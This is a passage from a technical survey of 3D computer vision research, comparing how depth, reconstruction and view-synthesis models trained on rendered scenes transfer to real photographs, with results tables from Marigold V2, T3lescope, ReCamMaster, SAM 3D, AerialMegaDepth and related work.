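| Marigold V2 | 74,000, all rendered | 3.6 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Depth Anything V2 | 62.6 million | 4.5 | 6.5 | 7.4 | 13.1 | 6.6 |
| π³ | over 9 million | 2.9 | 2.1 (trained on ScanNet) | 5.9 | 2.9 | 4.4 |

Marigold V2, fine-tuned on 74,000 rendered images, did better than Depth Anything V2 on all five datasets and about as well as π³ on two of them. Fine-tuning on simulated scenes evidently doesn't prevent a model from estimating depth accurately in real ones.

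Marigold V2 improved on the first Marigold because Pavlovic and colleagues changed the training losses and started from a newer image model, Qwen-Image-Edit, not because they used more rendered images. With the new losses, the average error over the five sets was 7.1 percent when they started from an old version of Stable Diffusion and 4.1 percent when they started from Qwen. Such image models are trained on billions of pictures, so much of Marigold V2's ability to handle real rooms probably came from photographs.

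*D³-Predictor* (Xia, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested how much additional rendered images help. The researchers also started from Stable Diffusion and trained versions on different numbers of images from Hypersim and Virtual KITTI. With 7,500 images, the relative error was 9.2 percent on KITTI and 6.1 percent on NYUv2. Doubling the number to 15,000 changed neither figure, and increasing it to 75,000 brought only marginal gains. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the limited diversity of the synthetic images. Adding 7,500 photographs, with depths estimated by another network, helped more than adding 7,500 renderings.

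A transfer gap shows up as a plateau like this, but the error at which the curve levels off depends on the model as well as the images. Marigold V2 reached 5.4 percent error on KITTI after training on about the same number of rendered images. The two teams fit scale and offset differently, but both list 9.9 percent for the original Marigold on KITTI, so the comparison is probably fair. The flat curve in *D³-Predictor* therefore doesn't show a limit on what models can learn from rendered images.

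### Room layout from a headset

If diversity is the bottleneck, more scenes should help more than more images of the same scenes. Avetisyan, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *SceneScript*, count only 461 scenes in Hypersim, so a large training set taken from it mostly repeats the same interiors from other positions. Their own dataset, Aria Synthetic Environments, has 100,000 simulated interiors. The team, mostly at Meta, built it for Aria, a head-worn recording device, and made each training example in four steps:

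1. Start with a floor plan and a matching 3D model with furniture, materials and lights.
2. Simulate the path of a person walking through it with the device on.
3. Render realistic video from that path, along with the true depths and object outlines.
4. Run the software for real Aria recordings on the rendered video. It tracks the camera and returns a cloud of 3D points.

The simulator has the exact position of every surface, but the network receives points with the noise and gaps that camera tracking produces. This prepares it for the imperfect inputs it will get from real rooms.

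SceneScript, the network trained on these scenes, represents a room as a list of text commands. One command creates a wall from two corners and a height, and others add doors, windows and boxes around objects. The network first compresses the point cloud on a 5-centimetre grid, and a transformer then writes the commands one number at a time. The walls it produces are always flat and upright, so little of the noise in the point cloud can carry over into them.

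Avetisyan and colleagues tested three kinds of input: points alone, points with image features attached, and images without a point cloud. The table gives scores for two of these on 1,000 held-out simulated scenes. A predicted wall, door or window counts as correct if every corner is within 5 centimetres of its true position. The F1 score combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of true elements found, and a perfect score is 1.

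| Input | Walls | Doors | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points with image features | 0.943 | 0.959 | 0.806 |
| Images only | 0.687 | 0.798 | 0.497 |

The image-only version also got much worse as the number of rooms increased, while the versions with points did not. Avetisyan and colleagues suspect that the image-only version doesn't account for walls blocking the view, so it applies what an image shows to rooms behind the visible wall.

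These numbers measure performance on new scenes from the same generator, like the Generative Query Network's held-out rooms. For real headset recordings, the paper shows example reconstructions and refers to videos. In these, a model trained only on simulated scenes recovers the layout of real interiors and builds tables, chairs and sofas from simple blocks. The team also ran the model live in a virtual-reality headset, where each reconstruction took two to five seconds. The examples show that transfer is possible, but they don't measure how much accuracy the model loses on real rooms.

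Point clouds make that transfer plausible because they contain no colours or lighting. The tracking software therefore has to handle the difference between renderings and photographs, which it does by matching image patches geometrically. A view synthesis model needs the colours, so it can't avoid the difference this way.

### T3lescope: complete surfaces from photographs

*T3lescope*, by researchers at the Japanese company Preferred Networks and the University of Tokyo, provides the most detailed measurements on real rooms. The model turns posed photographs into a mesh, a surface made of small triangles. Its designers adapted TRELLIS.2, a generator of single 3D objects, to work on one cube of space at a time:

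1. Depth Anything 3, a feed-forward network that estimates a depth map for every photograph, gives a rough idea of where the surfaces are. The program covers that region with overlapping cubes, 4 metres wide in the ScanNet++ tests, and selects the parts of the photographs that show each cube best.
2. A first network divides each cube into 64 × 64 × 64 small cells, called voxels, and decides which ones contain a surface. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in 12 steps. At each step it projects the voxels into the photographs and uses the image features found there, which come from DINOv3, an encoder pretrained on photographs.
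3. A second network works in the same way and generates the detailed surface inside the occupied voxels.
4. After every step, the program averages the predictions where cubes overlap, so that neighbouring surfaces join.
5. The program then replaces the cubes with new ones half as wide, keeps only those near a surface, and repeats the process with sharper image crops. In the ScanNet++ tests it stops at cubes 1 metre wide.

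The smaller cubes do not start from pure noise. If x₀ is the coarse result in coded form and ε is random noise, the first network starts from

x = (1 − t) x₀ + t ε, with t = 0.8

(leaving out a negligible constant). This keeps enough of the coarse result to set the overall layout while leaving the detail open. With 32 photographs of a large interior, starting from pure noise instead increased the average distance between the predicted and true surfaces from 2.1 to 10.5 centimetres. With 256 photographs, starting from pure noise placed more of the surface within 2 centimetres of the truth, although the average distance was still larger. The coarse layout therefore helped most when the photographs left a lot undetermined.

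The networks receive no information about a cube's size or position. They were trained on room cubes from 1 to 6 metres wide, all rescaled to the same size. This should make them less sensitive to a scene's scale than a model trained on rooms of one width.

### What T3lescope trained on

Noguchi and colleagues first trained the adapted generator on renderings of single objects. They then fine-tuned it on 3,297 simulated scenes, each rendered from 256 viewpoints:

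| Training scenes | Number | Share of training examples |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE-10K, single rooms | 2,000 | 40% |
| 3D-FRONT, single rooms | 997 | 20% |
| Procedural houses with three to six rooms | 200 | 25% |
| Procedural fields of grass with scattered objects | 100 | 15% |

The simulated cameras closely match the real ones. The indoor renderings have the same image size and wide field of view as the ScanNet++ photographs. In the procedural houses, the height and tilt of the cameras also follow the distribution in ScanNet++. This removes much of the camera difference, so the test mainly measures how well models handle the change from simulated to real appearance and content.

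The paper describes the general model as "trained exclusively on synthetic data". That is accurate for the scenes and surfaces it learned to reconstruct, but the model also relies on DINOv3, which learned from photographs. At test time, the method uses Depth Anything 3 only to place the first cubes and choose image crops, and its depths never enter the mesh. The city-block results come from a separate model trained on real street photographs, so they are not evidence about training on simulated scenes.

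### Scores on real rooms

The main test uses the 25 largest of the 50 ScanNet++ validation scenes. The table compares T3lescope with Depth Anything 3, GenRecon (an earlier method also built on TRELLIS.2) and two methods that fit splats to each scene. The depth error is the average difference between predicted and true depth, seen from cameras that supplied none of the input images. The angle error measures how far the predicted surfaces tilt away from the true ones. The F-score combines the share of the predicted surface within 2 centimetres of the true one with the share of the true surface within 2 centimetres of the prediction (higher is better). Each cell gives the result with 32 photographs, then with 256.

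| Method | Depth error (cm) | Angle error (degrees) | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| T3lescope | 5.7 / 5.6 | 16.3 / 15.6 | 0.72 / 0.72 |
| Depth Anything 3 | 8.1 / 8.2 | 28.0 / 20.8 | 0.78 / 0.79 |
| GenRecon | 11.8 / 10.5 | 20.9 / 20.0 | 0.28 / 0.28 |
| 2D Gaussian splatting | 14.3 / 9.3 | 38.4 / 32.2 | 0.48 / 0.53 |
| GaussianWrapping | 34.7 / 32.0 | 36.0 / 30.1 | 0.44 / 0.61 |

T3lescope had the lowest depth and angle errors. Depth Anything 3 placed more of the surface within 2 centimetres of its true position, but its reconstruction was bumpier and lacked small objects on a desk. On the 25 smaller scenes, Depth Anything 3 had a lower depth error than T3lescope with 32 photographs (2.6 centimetres against 3.2), so T3lescope's advantage in depth is specific to large interiors. T3lescope was also slow, averaging 89 minutes for a large scene on one high-end processor, about as long as per-scene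 fitting.

The fitting methods improved with more photographs, while T3lescope hardly changed. This affected the results on Tanks and Temples, because its tests require accuracy of 3 to 25 millimetres. On three small scenes with 256 photographs, GaussianWrapping had an F-score of 0.65 and T3lescope 0.35. Noguchi and colleagues explain that T3lescope's surfaces can be slightly displaced because it doesn't fit the images pixel by pixel. On three large scenes with only 16 photographs, T3lescope scored 0.19, Depth Anything 3 scored 0.11 and the best fitting method 0.10. In the meeting room, the only interior among the six scenes, T3lescope scored higher than every other method even with 256 photographs.

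T3lescope also reconstructed the windows of a photographed truck as complete surfaces, which none of the other methods did, and recovered glass bottles in another capture. Exact simulated labels probably helped, since every window in the training scenes had a complete surface. The evidence for glass is mostly visual, because a correct pane does not raise the ScanNet++ scores if the laser scan lacks it.

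### Missing walls

The researchers first fine-tuned the model only on single rooms, and its output for real ScanNet++ scenes with several rooms lacked walls and ceilings. They built the procedural houses to correct this. They built the grass fields because the model smoothed over real grass.

A version of the model trained without the houses and the grass left out the left and far walls of a real multi-room scene, which the full model reconstructed. In an outdoor scene with a large loader, the version without them turned the grass into a flat sheet. The comparison includes only pictures, not scores, and it removes both kinds of scene at once. But fields of grass contain no walls, so the houses are almost certainly responsible for the indoor improvement.

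This failure came from the layout of the training scenes and had little to do with realistic textures or furniture. The single rooms had walls, but they weren't joined to other rooms by doorways. Depth and surface predictions may transfer well between different appearances and still fail when the training scenes leave out a common kind of layout. Once the researchers had found the gap, just 200 houses were enough to restore the walls in the example shown. They found it on ScanNet++ itself, though, so their final test there was slightly easier than a first attempt on an unknown dataset.

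T3lescope still reconstructs distant ground and trees badly, even when the program places large cubes far from the cameras. Noguchi and colleagues suggest that the training scenes may be too uniform.

### From shape to new pictures

Accurate shape covers part of the work of drawing a new view. If a surface at distance d is wrong by a small amount e, moving the camera sideways by b shifts it in the image by the wrong amount:

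shift error ≈ f b e / d²

In the earlier example (a 256-pixel image with f = 222 pixels, a surface 3 metres away and a half-metre move), T3lescope's average depth error of 5.7 centimetres gives a shift error of about 0.7 pixels. A program could therefore copy the colours of most visible surfaces from the photographs to nearly the right place. Some depth errors are much larger than the average, however. The root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large errors, is 21 centimetres, and errors of that size would visibly displace objects in a new view.

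A network could recover a room's shape perfectly and still render the room badly. It also has to invent colours for surfaces that no photograph shows, move reflections correctly, and adjust the brightness to suit the new camera, and the shape tests don't measure any of these.

This success probably carries over to some types of view-synthesis model more than others. GS-LRM mainly has to find depths, so its task is close to the ones tested here. The transformer of Jin and colleagues has to produce every colour itself, so the accuracy of depth networks is weaker evidence that it can handle real photographs.

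The shape results also don't measure the synthetic-to-real gap, because the systems compared differ in design as well as training data. ScanNet++ has laser scans and photographs of the same rooms, so researchers could fine-tune one copy of T3lescope on ScanNet++ training scenes and another on simulated rooms, then compare them on the same held-out rooms. The copy trained on ScanNet++ would be at a disadvantage on glass, because the scans are missing windows.

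## What real images add to synthetic training

T3lescope learned to reconstruct surfaces from simulated scenes alone, but it uses an encoder already trained on photographs. Many systems described as trained on synthetic data also rely on photographs. A network may train on them before its synthetic training or in a final stage afterward. Researchers also train networks on photographs labelled by another network, and on views generated from a photograph. This makes it harder to tell how well training on simulated scenes transfers to real ones, because a network that renders a real kitchen well may have learned about kitchens from photographs and only about camera movement from the simulator.

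### Where a prior from photographs matters

Let h be one possible appearance of a surface in the new view, and let C be the context images. By Bayes' rule, its probability is

p(h | C) ∝ p(C | h) p(h)

where p(h) is the prior. If the context images show the surface clearly, p(C | h) is close to zero for all but a few appearances, and the prior hardly matters. If no image shows the surface, p(C | h) is nearly the same for many appearances, and the result depends mostly on p(h). The front of a sofa does give some hints about its back, but a model has to learn that connection from its training images too.

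Xie and colleagues report that their model trained on random shapes fell short mainly on unseen surfaces. Random shapes can't teach a model what the back of a real product looks like, but an image generator pretrained on photographs has learned a good deal about it.

Zero-1-to-3 used this idea in 2023, fine-tuning the image generator Stable Diffusion on renderings of Objaverse objects, with the change of camera position as an extra input. The fine-tuned model could draw unseen sides of photographed objects, although all its training pairs were rendered. In 2024, Generative Camera Dolly extended the approach to moving scenes by fine-tuning a video generator on scenes from the Kubric simulator. It worked well on similar simulated videos but much less well on real ones. *ReCamMaster* (Bai, Xia et al., 2025) attributes this to the narrow training scenes and the way the source video entered the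 network. So pretraining on real videos doesn't by itself guarantee transfer.

### Refilming real videos

ReCamMaster takes a video and a new camera path and generates a video of the same events filmed along that path. Training it requires videos of the same events from several moving cameras at once, which are very expensive to film in reality. Bai and colleagues therefore rendered 136,000 videos of 13,600 scenes in Unreal Engine 5, a game engine. They placed animated characters in 40 detailed environments and filmed each scene with ten synchronised cameras. In each training example, one camera's video was the input and another's was the target.

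The network started as a text-to-video generator, and the team took three precautions to preserve its abilities and make it work on real input:

1. They fine-tuned only a new camera encoder and the attention layers that relate different places and times in the video, and froze everything else.
2. They added moderate noise to the source video during training, to hide features peculiar to Unreal Engine renderings.
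3. They removed the whole source video in 20 percent of examples and all but its first frame in another 20 percent, so the network had to practise inventing content.

The table gives FID and FVD scores for versions of the model tested on 1,000 real videos. Both metrics use a pretrained network's features to compare the statistics of generated and real images (FID) or videos (FVD), and lower scores are better.

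| Training method | FID | FVD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.67 | 171.80 |
| Most layers frozen | 59.47 | 132.58 |
| Source frames sometimes removed | 62.39 | 149.52 |
| Both changes | 57.10 | 122.74 |

Freezing most layers lowered FVD by 23 percent with no change in the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning had probably overwritten some of what the generator had learned about real videos. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the added noise. The full contribution of pretraining is also unknown, because Bai and colleagues didn't train a version from scratch.

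The choice of simulated scenes still mattered. An early training set had only 500 scenes in one environment and 20 camera paths. The model trained on it had an FVD of 179.22 and a camera rotation error of 1.98, compared with a rotation error of 1.22 for the full set. Two alternative ways of feeding the source video into the network made the generated videos take on the rendered look of the training scenes. Some weaknesses, such as badly drawn hands, came from the pretrained generator.

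Later models of this type still rely on the same engine. *Beyond Inpainting* (2026) uses 8,000 rendered videos of 1,000 scenes, and *CameraAnything* (2026) adds changes of focal length and abrupt cuts between camera positions. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Geo-Align*, argue that models fine-tuned on such data often follow the requested camera path poorly when the input is a real video, and get the scale of the movement wrong. They had no real footage of the target views to train on, so they used reinforcement learning:

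1. Take a real video of a walk through a city, and a camera path from an unrelated collection of video-game recordings. Rescale the path to a plausible speed.
2. Generate 12 versions of the video along that path.
3. Estimate the path that each version actually follows with MapAnything, a network that recovers camera positions in real units of length.
4. Score each version on how closely it follows the requested path, and add quality ratings from two other networks.
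5. Adjust the model so that versions scoring above the group's average become more likely.

The position error for one version is

D = Σ wᵢ ‖tᵢ − t̂ᵢ‖

where tᵢ is the requested camera position at frame i, t̂ᵢ is the estimated one, and the weight wᵢ grows over the video because these models drift most in the later frames. A second error of the same form covers rotation. The starting model was ReDirector, itself a pretrained video generator fine-tuned on synthetic data. After about 130 hours of further training on 64 graphics processors, Li, Guo and colleagues report more accurate camera paths and better picture quality on DAVIS, a set of real videos.

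This procedure allows training on real videos without a second camera, but it gives weaker guidance than a true target image. The scores depend on the camera path and on how good the video looks, so they may not penalise the model for inventing a plausible but wrong wall.

### The same model with and without pretraining

The cleanest way to measure the effect of pretraining would be to train the same network twice on the same simulated rooms, once from pretrained weights and once from random ones, and test both versions on photographs. *Repurposing Geometric Foundation Models for Multi-view Diffusion* (2026) includes a similar comparison for view synthesis, though not specifically for synthetic scenes. In that comparison, MVGenMaster, which is normally fine-tuned from a text-to-image generator, did substantially worse on the photographs of Mip-NeRF 360 when trained from scratch.

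The paper's explanation is that the pretrained version better tolerated distorted inputs. MVGenMaster uses estimated depth to shift pixels from the context images into the new view, which distorts the result when the depth doesn't match the camera parameters. Learning how photographs look may therefore help a model render visible surfaces as well as hidden ones, because the model can correct an implausible picture.

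Other experiments keep the method but change the pretrained generator. *Taming Video Models for 3D and 4D Generation via Zero-Shot Camera Control* (2025) introduces WorldForge, which steers an existing video generator along a camera path without further training. When the researchers replaced Stable Video Diffusion with the newer Wan 2.1, the error in the camera path fell from 0.265 to 0.077. They attribute the older model's poor result to its smaller size and weaker knowledge of the world. The two generators also differ in design, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of their training videos.

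A strong generator may need few additional scenes. *FrameCrafter* (2026) adapts a video generator to view synthesis with 1,000 training scenes. Its results are competitive with those of models trained on much larger multi-view collections, and they improve with larger generators. If the same holds for simulated scenes, fine-tuning would mainly have to teach the model to follow camera instructions, and a modest number of rooms might be enough.

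A larger pretrained model isn't always better, though. Xia and colleagues replaced Stable Diffusion in their depth network with FLUX.1, a generator more than 15 times as large, and trained both versions on 7,500 rendered images. The error was slightly higher with FLUX.1, at 9.5 percent against 9.2 on KITTI and 6.5 against 6.1 on NYUv2. FLUX.1 had learned from images of much higher resolution than the team could use, which may explain the result. Pavlovic and colleagues had much more success with a newer generator in Marigold V2.

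Pretraining doesn't have to involve an image generator. *From Rays to Projections* (2026) reports that a feed-forward view synthesis model reached 25.13 dB when trained from scratch, and that pretraining on DL3DV's photographs gave the largest improvement. The researchers credit this to the dataset's size and variety. DL3DV has several views of each place, so a model can learn from it both what places look like and how views relate.

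### SAM 3D: from rendered objects to photographs

Pretrained parts bring in real images before synthetic training, but Chen, Chu and colleagues (2025) mainly added them afterwards in *SAM 3D*. Their model, built at Meta, takes one photograph and the outline of an object in it, and returns the object's full shape, texture and position, so a program can draw it from any side. The model depends heavily on its prior because much of the object is hidden and a single photograph provides no other views to match.

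Training had three stages:

1. The model learned to reconstruct isolated objects from renderings of 2.7 million 3D models.
2. The team pasted rendered objects into photographs, sometimes behind other objects, and produced 61 million semi-synthetic examples. Each has a real background and an exactly known 3D shape.
3. They fine-tuned the model on objects that really appear in photographs, using shapes that people had selected or made.

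The third stage was difficult because most people can't build a 3D model from a photograph, and a professional may need hours. Most people can choose the best match from several options, however. Annotators therefore picked from eight candidate shapes and rated their choice. If each candidate independently had a 10 percent chance of being good enough, a set of eight would contain at least one good candidate with probability

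1 − (1 − 0.1)⁸ ≈ 0.57

At first the candidates came from other models and from searches of 3D collections. As SAM 3D improved, the team used it to generate more of them, and it eventually supplied about 80 percent of the annotated data. Professional artists modelled a small share of the objects for which no candidate was acceptable. In total, the team annotated almost a million photographs with about 3.14 million shapes.

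The table shows results on 1,000 objects in real photographs after each addition to the training. Artists made the reference shapes. The F1 score is the same kind of measure as T3lescope's F-score. The distance is the average gap between the predicted and reference surfaces, relative to the object's size. Preference training teaches the model to favour shapes that annotators chose over those they rejected.

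| Training so far | F1 (higher is better) | Distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered objects | 0.1349 | 0.1036 |
| + rendered objects in photographs | 0.1705 | 0.0760 |
| + real objects with selected shapes | 0.2027 | 0.0578 |
| + preference training | 0.2156 | 0.0498 |
| + real objects with artists' shapes | 0.2331 | 0.0445 |
| + more preference training | 0.2344 | 0.0400 |

The real stage, shown in the last four rows, accounts for 64 percent of the total rise in F1 and nearly halved the distance. Its final round used about a tenth as many training tokens as the two earlier stages combined. Real objects clearly helped, but the stage also added human judgement and higher-quality shapes, so the gain didn't come only from switching from renderings to photographs.

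A comparison with six competing models, all built to reconstruct isolated objects, also suggests that the real stage helped most with the clutter, distance and partial views of ordinary photographs. The best of the six had an F1 score of 0.1629 on the photographs, close to SAM 3D's score before the real stage. On images of isolated objects, SAM 3D's final version was about level with its competitors.

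Chen and colleagues conclude that synthetic pretraining generalises if enough training on natural images follows it. They did not train a version without the synthetic stages, so the results don't show how many real examples those stages saved. The first synthetic stage also relied indirectly on real images, because it used DINOv2, an encoder pretrained on photographs.

Even a small set of real images can help with a narrow task. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-to-Executable Procedural Reconstruction of Buildings*, trained a network to recognise features of windows and entrances, such as arches, sills and stairs, from small crops of building fronts. Trained only on rendered crops, it averaged 86.8 percent accuracy on 107 real ones. Adding 100 real crops from other buildings to the training set raised this to 94.0 percent, more than halving the error rate. The real training and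 test crops came from the same two photo collections, so the gain might be smaller on photographs from elsewhere. The task is also much easier than rendering a room, because the network only chooses from a limited set of descriptions.

### Photographs labelled by other networks

SAM 3D's annotators mostly checked shapes that a model had proposed. Pseudo-labelling leaves out the human check and treats a network's predictions for unlabelled photographs as the correct answers. Depth Anything V2 (2024) trained a large teacher network only on synthetic images, which have exact depths, and used it to estimate depth in about 62 million photographs. It then trained smaller networks on those photographs and estimates. Depth Anything 3 also trains a teacher on synthetic data, and aligns the teacher's estimates with sparse or noisy depth measurements from real scenes.

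Using both kinds of image is meant to combine the accurate depth of renderings around fine details with the far wider range of places in photographs. The student network can also learn to give sensible results on photographs with noise, odd lighting and unfamiliar objects. But any consistent error by the teacher becomes part of the training data, and adding more photographs won't remove it.

Xia and colleagues also used pseudo-labels for the 7,500 photographs that helped their depth network more than extra renderings did. The photographs were everyday pictures from COCO, a large collection of labelled images, and a network called Depth Pro estimated their depths. Adding them lowered the error from 9.2 to 8.7 percent on KITTI's roads but only from 6.1 to 6.0 percent on NYUv2's rooms, perhaps because most of the renderings already showed interiors.

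Part of the gain may have come from Depth Pro's labels, which reflect some of what that model learned from more than twenty training datasets. The experiment therefore measures the combined value of the photographs and those labels.

View synthesis needs estimated labels only for camera positions, because a second photograph of the same room already provides the correct colours. Li, Guo and colleagues used MapAnything to estimate these positions for their city walks. This makes ordinary video usable as training data, but it introduces the pose errors discussed earlier.

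### Generated views with a real photograph as the target

If there is only one photograph of a place, an image generator can supply the missing views. In *Scaling Transformer-Based Novel View Synthesis Models with Token Disentanglement and Synthetic Data*, Nair, Kaza and colleagues (2025) used CAT3D, a diffusion model that generates new views of a scene from one or a few images. They wanted more variety because existing multi-view datasets together contain fewer than 100,000 scenes.

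The obvious approach would be to use the real photograph as the input and a generated view as the target. They did the reverse:

1. Take a real image and choose a random smooth camera path around it.
2. Generate seven other views along the path with CAT3D. A variant starts from three real images and generates five.
3. Choose two of the generated views as inputs.
4. Train the view synthesis model to draw the real image from them.

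The reason has to do with what a model learns from flawed targets. Suppose a generated target equals x + a, where x is what a camera would have recorded and a is the generator's error. Since squared error rewards the average, the best prediction is

E[x + a | inputs] = E[x | inputs] + E[a | inputs]

Random errors average out, but systematic ones, such as smeared textures, remain in the second term, and the model learns to reproduce them. With a real image as the target, the second term disappears. Only the inputs are then flawed, and the model learns to compensate for those flaws.

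Putting the flaws in the inputs has a cost, however. If the generated views contradict the real image, the inputs no longer determine the correct answer, and the model may learn to blur or to trust its inputs less. Nair and colleagues found that the transformer of Jin and colleagues, LVSM, was especially vulnerable. LVSM processes the tokens of the context images and of the new view with the same weights, and their internal features stay very similar from layer to layer. Flaws in the inputs can therefore pass into the output. Their modified network tells the two kinds of token apart by rescaling and shifting them differently:

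Mod(x) = (1 + σ)x + μ

Here x is a token's vector. The network learns two pairs of σ and μ values for each layer, one for context tokens and one for target tokens.

The table shows PSNR in decibels on photographs, with two input views. All versions started with the property videos of RealEstate10K. The generated set was about half as large as RealEstate10K.

| Model | Training images | RealEstate10K | ACID | DL3DV |
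|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVSM | RealEstate10K | 28.89 | 28.29 | 20.52 |
| LVSM | + generated views | 28.49 | 28.16 | 20.21 |
| LVSM | + generated views and real DL3DV | 28.10 | 28.79 | 21.37 |
| Modified network | RealEstate10K | 30.02 | 29.31 | 21.18 |
| Modified network | + generated views | 29.97 | 29.37 | 21.27 |
| Modified network | + generated views and real DL3DV | 29.78 | 30.13 | 23.14 |

Training with generated views made LVSM worse on all three test sets, even when the target images were real. On DL3DV, its squared error rose by about 7 percent. Generated views improved the modified network by 0.09 dB on DL3DV, reducing its squared error by about 2 percent. Changing the network alone gave an improvement of 0.66 dB, roughly seven times as much as adding the generated data.

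Even that small gain may not reflect performance on unfamiliar scenes, because Nair and colleagues generated the extra views from both RealEstate10K and DL3DV. The aerial coastlines of ACID are a cleaner test, and the modified network gained only 0.06 dB on them. The paper's conclusion that synthetic data "significantly improves cross-dataset performance" is hard to reconcile with these figures. In the discussion, Nair and colleagues describe reconstruction quality as comparable to that of the model trained only on real data.

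CAT3D's own training may explain part of this. Its only training set of whole scenes was RealEstate10K, which the view synthesis models already had, and the rest of its data showed single objects. CAT3D could produce new pictures, but its training data contained little additional information about how whole places look from different positions.

Adding real scenes from DL3DV had a much larger effect. The modified network's score on DL3DV rose from 21.27 to 23.14 dB, a 35 percent reduction in squared error. The test scenes were new, but the network had now trained on other scenes from the same dataset. On ACID, which was still absent from the training data, the score rose from 29.37 to 30.13 dB, a 16 percent reduction in squared error. The ACID gain is therefore the better estimate of how much additional real scenes improve general ability, and it is more than ten times the gain in decibels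 from generated views.

Scores on RealEstate10K fell slightly with each addition, probably because the number of training steps stayed the same, leaving fewer for property videos. Nair and colleagues did not test real DL3DV scenes without the generated views, so the generated views might have added nothing, or even done harm, once the real scenes were available.

### Renderings of real places, combined with photographs

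Renderings can also start from a 3D model of a real place. In *AerialMegaDepth*, Vuong, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) used renderings from Google Earth, whose 3D city models are covered with real photographs. They call these renderings pseudo-synthetic. They wanted to help networks relate a ground-level photograph to one taken from a drone. DUSt3R, which predicts 3D points from pairs of images, nearly always failed at this because its training data rarely showed the same place from both heights.

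The team chose 137 landmarks and used Google Earth to render 600 images of each, at heights from 1 to 350 metres. Google Earth's models look convincing from above but distorted at street level, and they lack passers-by and realistic lighting. The team therefore added almost 50,000 tourist photographs taken from the ground. They matched features in each photograph to the renderings to work out where the photographer stood. This put both kinds of image in one coordinate system and gave about 1.5 million training pairs.

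They then fine-tuned DUSt3R on different data and tested it on real pairs of ground and drone images from places it hadn't seen in training. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which it estimated rotation and direction correctly. Rotation is the angle between the two cameras, and direction is the line from one camera to the other. Each estimate counts as correct if it is within 5 degrees of the truth.

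| Fine-tuning data | Rotation correct | Direction correct | 3D points within 1 metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.20 | 2.75 | 42.16 |
| MatrixCity, a fully synthetic city | 17.85 | 11.33 | 47.13 |
| Google Earth renderings | 31.28 | 28.78 | 53.42 |
| Google Earth renderings and photographs | 55.96 | 46.48 | 62.33 |

The conference abstract by Vuong and colleagues gives lower figures for the same improvement in rotation, from under 3 percent to nearly 50 percent. Either way, the renderings helped a great deal, and the photographs then added almost as much again. The renderings provided viewpoints that tourists' cameras can't reach, and the photographs showed how real streets look.

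The mixed set was also about 60 percent larger than the renderings alone, but size probably isn't the main reason for its advantage. The photographs show the same 137 landmarks, so they add no new places, but they add different cameras, weather and crowds, which the test images taken from the ground would also have. MatrixCity and Google Earth are harder to compare, because the Google Earth set has both more realistic surfaces and more varied places.

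The benefit for generating new views was much smaller. Vuong and colleagues also fine-tuned ZeroNVS, a diffusion model that generates a new view from a single image, and tested it on producing ground-level views from aerial images. On real images, PSNR rose from 7.48 to 8.22 dB and LPIPS improved from 0.639 to 0.580. A PSNR of 8.22 dB still means a typical pixel error of about 99 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. The fine-tuned model matched the requested viewpoint better and its images looked more realistic, but an aerial image shows little of a building's front, so most of the new view had to come from the model's learned prior.

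## How models perform on scenes unlike their training data

A model trained on photographs can also do badly on other photographs if they show different kinds of places or come from cameras that move differently. Such test images are called out-of-distribution because they come from a different range of scenes, cameras or conditions than the training data. If a model trained on simulated rooms loses accuracy on real ones, it might have lost some of that accuracy even if it had been trained on photographs of other rooms. The accuracy that models lose when they are trained on one photographic dataset and tested on another is therefore a baseline for judging simulation.

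### From one set of photographs to another

Models sometimes perform almost as well on scenes unlike their training data. The modified network of Nair and colleagues scored 29.47 dB on the aerial coastlines of ACID after training on ACID, and 29.31 dB after training on the property videos of RealEstate10K. The second score means about 4 percent more squared error, although houses and coastlines have little in common. The researchers consider the camera views in the two datasets similar and ACID easy to reconstruct.

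The loss is much larger between RealEstate10K and DL3DV. In *One View Is Enough*, Ramanana Rahary, Dufour and colleagues (2026) trained OVIE, a model that generates a new view from one photograph. They first trained it on single images, using a method explained below, then fine-tuned one copy on RealEstate10K and another on DL3DV. The table shows PSNR in decibels.

| Fine-tuning photographs | RealEstate10K | DL3DV |
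|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 14.8 |
| RealEstate10K | 21.9 | 14.1 |
| DL3DV | 19.3 | 17.1 |

The two copies of OVIE differ only in which photographs they were fine-tuned on. On RealEstate10K, the copy fine-tuned on DL3DV scored 2.6 dB lower than the other. On DL3DV, it scored 3.0 dB higher, which means the other copy had twice the squared error. The model that Jiang and colleagues trained on random rooms scored 2.4 dB lower than their photograph-trained model on realistic renderings. These figures aren't directly comparable, because OVIE receives one image instead of 32 and has to guess more. Still, switching between two photographic datasets can evidently lower image quality by as much as people often blame on simulation.

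In tests by Ramanana Rahary and colleagues, fine-tuning on property videos made the model worse on DL3DV, while fine-tuning on DL3DV made it slightly better on property videos. The effect of fine-tuning therefore appears asymmetric, although they call it symmetric. DL3DV's greater variety and wider camera movement probably explain the difference.

*E3D-Bench* (Cong, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a broader comparison of 16 feed-forward 3D models, also found performance gaps between real datasets. The models that draw new views had mostly trained on one or two datasets and scored noticeably lower on unfamiliar ones. However, *YoNoSplat* produced coherent splats for ScanNet++ rooms without training on that dataset.

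Networks that estimate camera poses were often trained on a broader range of data, and Cong and colleagues were surprised by how well they handled drone footage. But the same networks failed on pairs of photographs with one taken from the air and the other from the ground. VGGT, one of the best, had an average rotation error of 0.3 degrees on street-driving videos and 77 degrees on the air-ground pairs. This gap is partly due to unfamiliarity, because fine-tuning on Vuong and colleagues' Google Earth data helped considerably. Neighbouring video frames are also much easier to relate than air-ground pairs.

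In *SpatialBench*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 41 versions of 3D models on 19 datasets. Accuracy was fairly high in ordinary indoor scenes, lower for head-worn cameras and lowest for cameras mounted on a robot's wrist. Existing training sets contain few head-worn views and almost no real wrist views. The team collected 5.5 million frames of both kinds and combined them with older data to train a model, starting from the weights of Depth Anything 3. With a few widely spaced input images, the average relative depth error fell from 9.5 to 5.0 percent. Some of the new frames came from simulators with randomised backgrounds, objects and camera positions, so simulation can also help fill gaps in photographic training data. On longer sequences, however, the average error in the camera's path rose from 1.16 to 1.44.

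### Camera spacing, number of views and resolution

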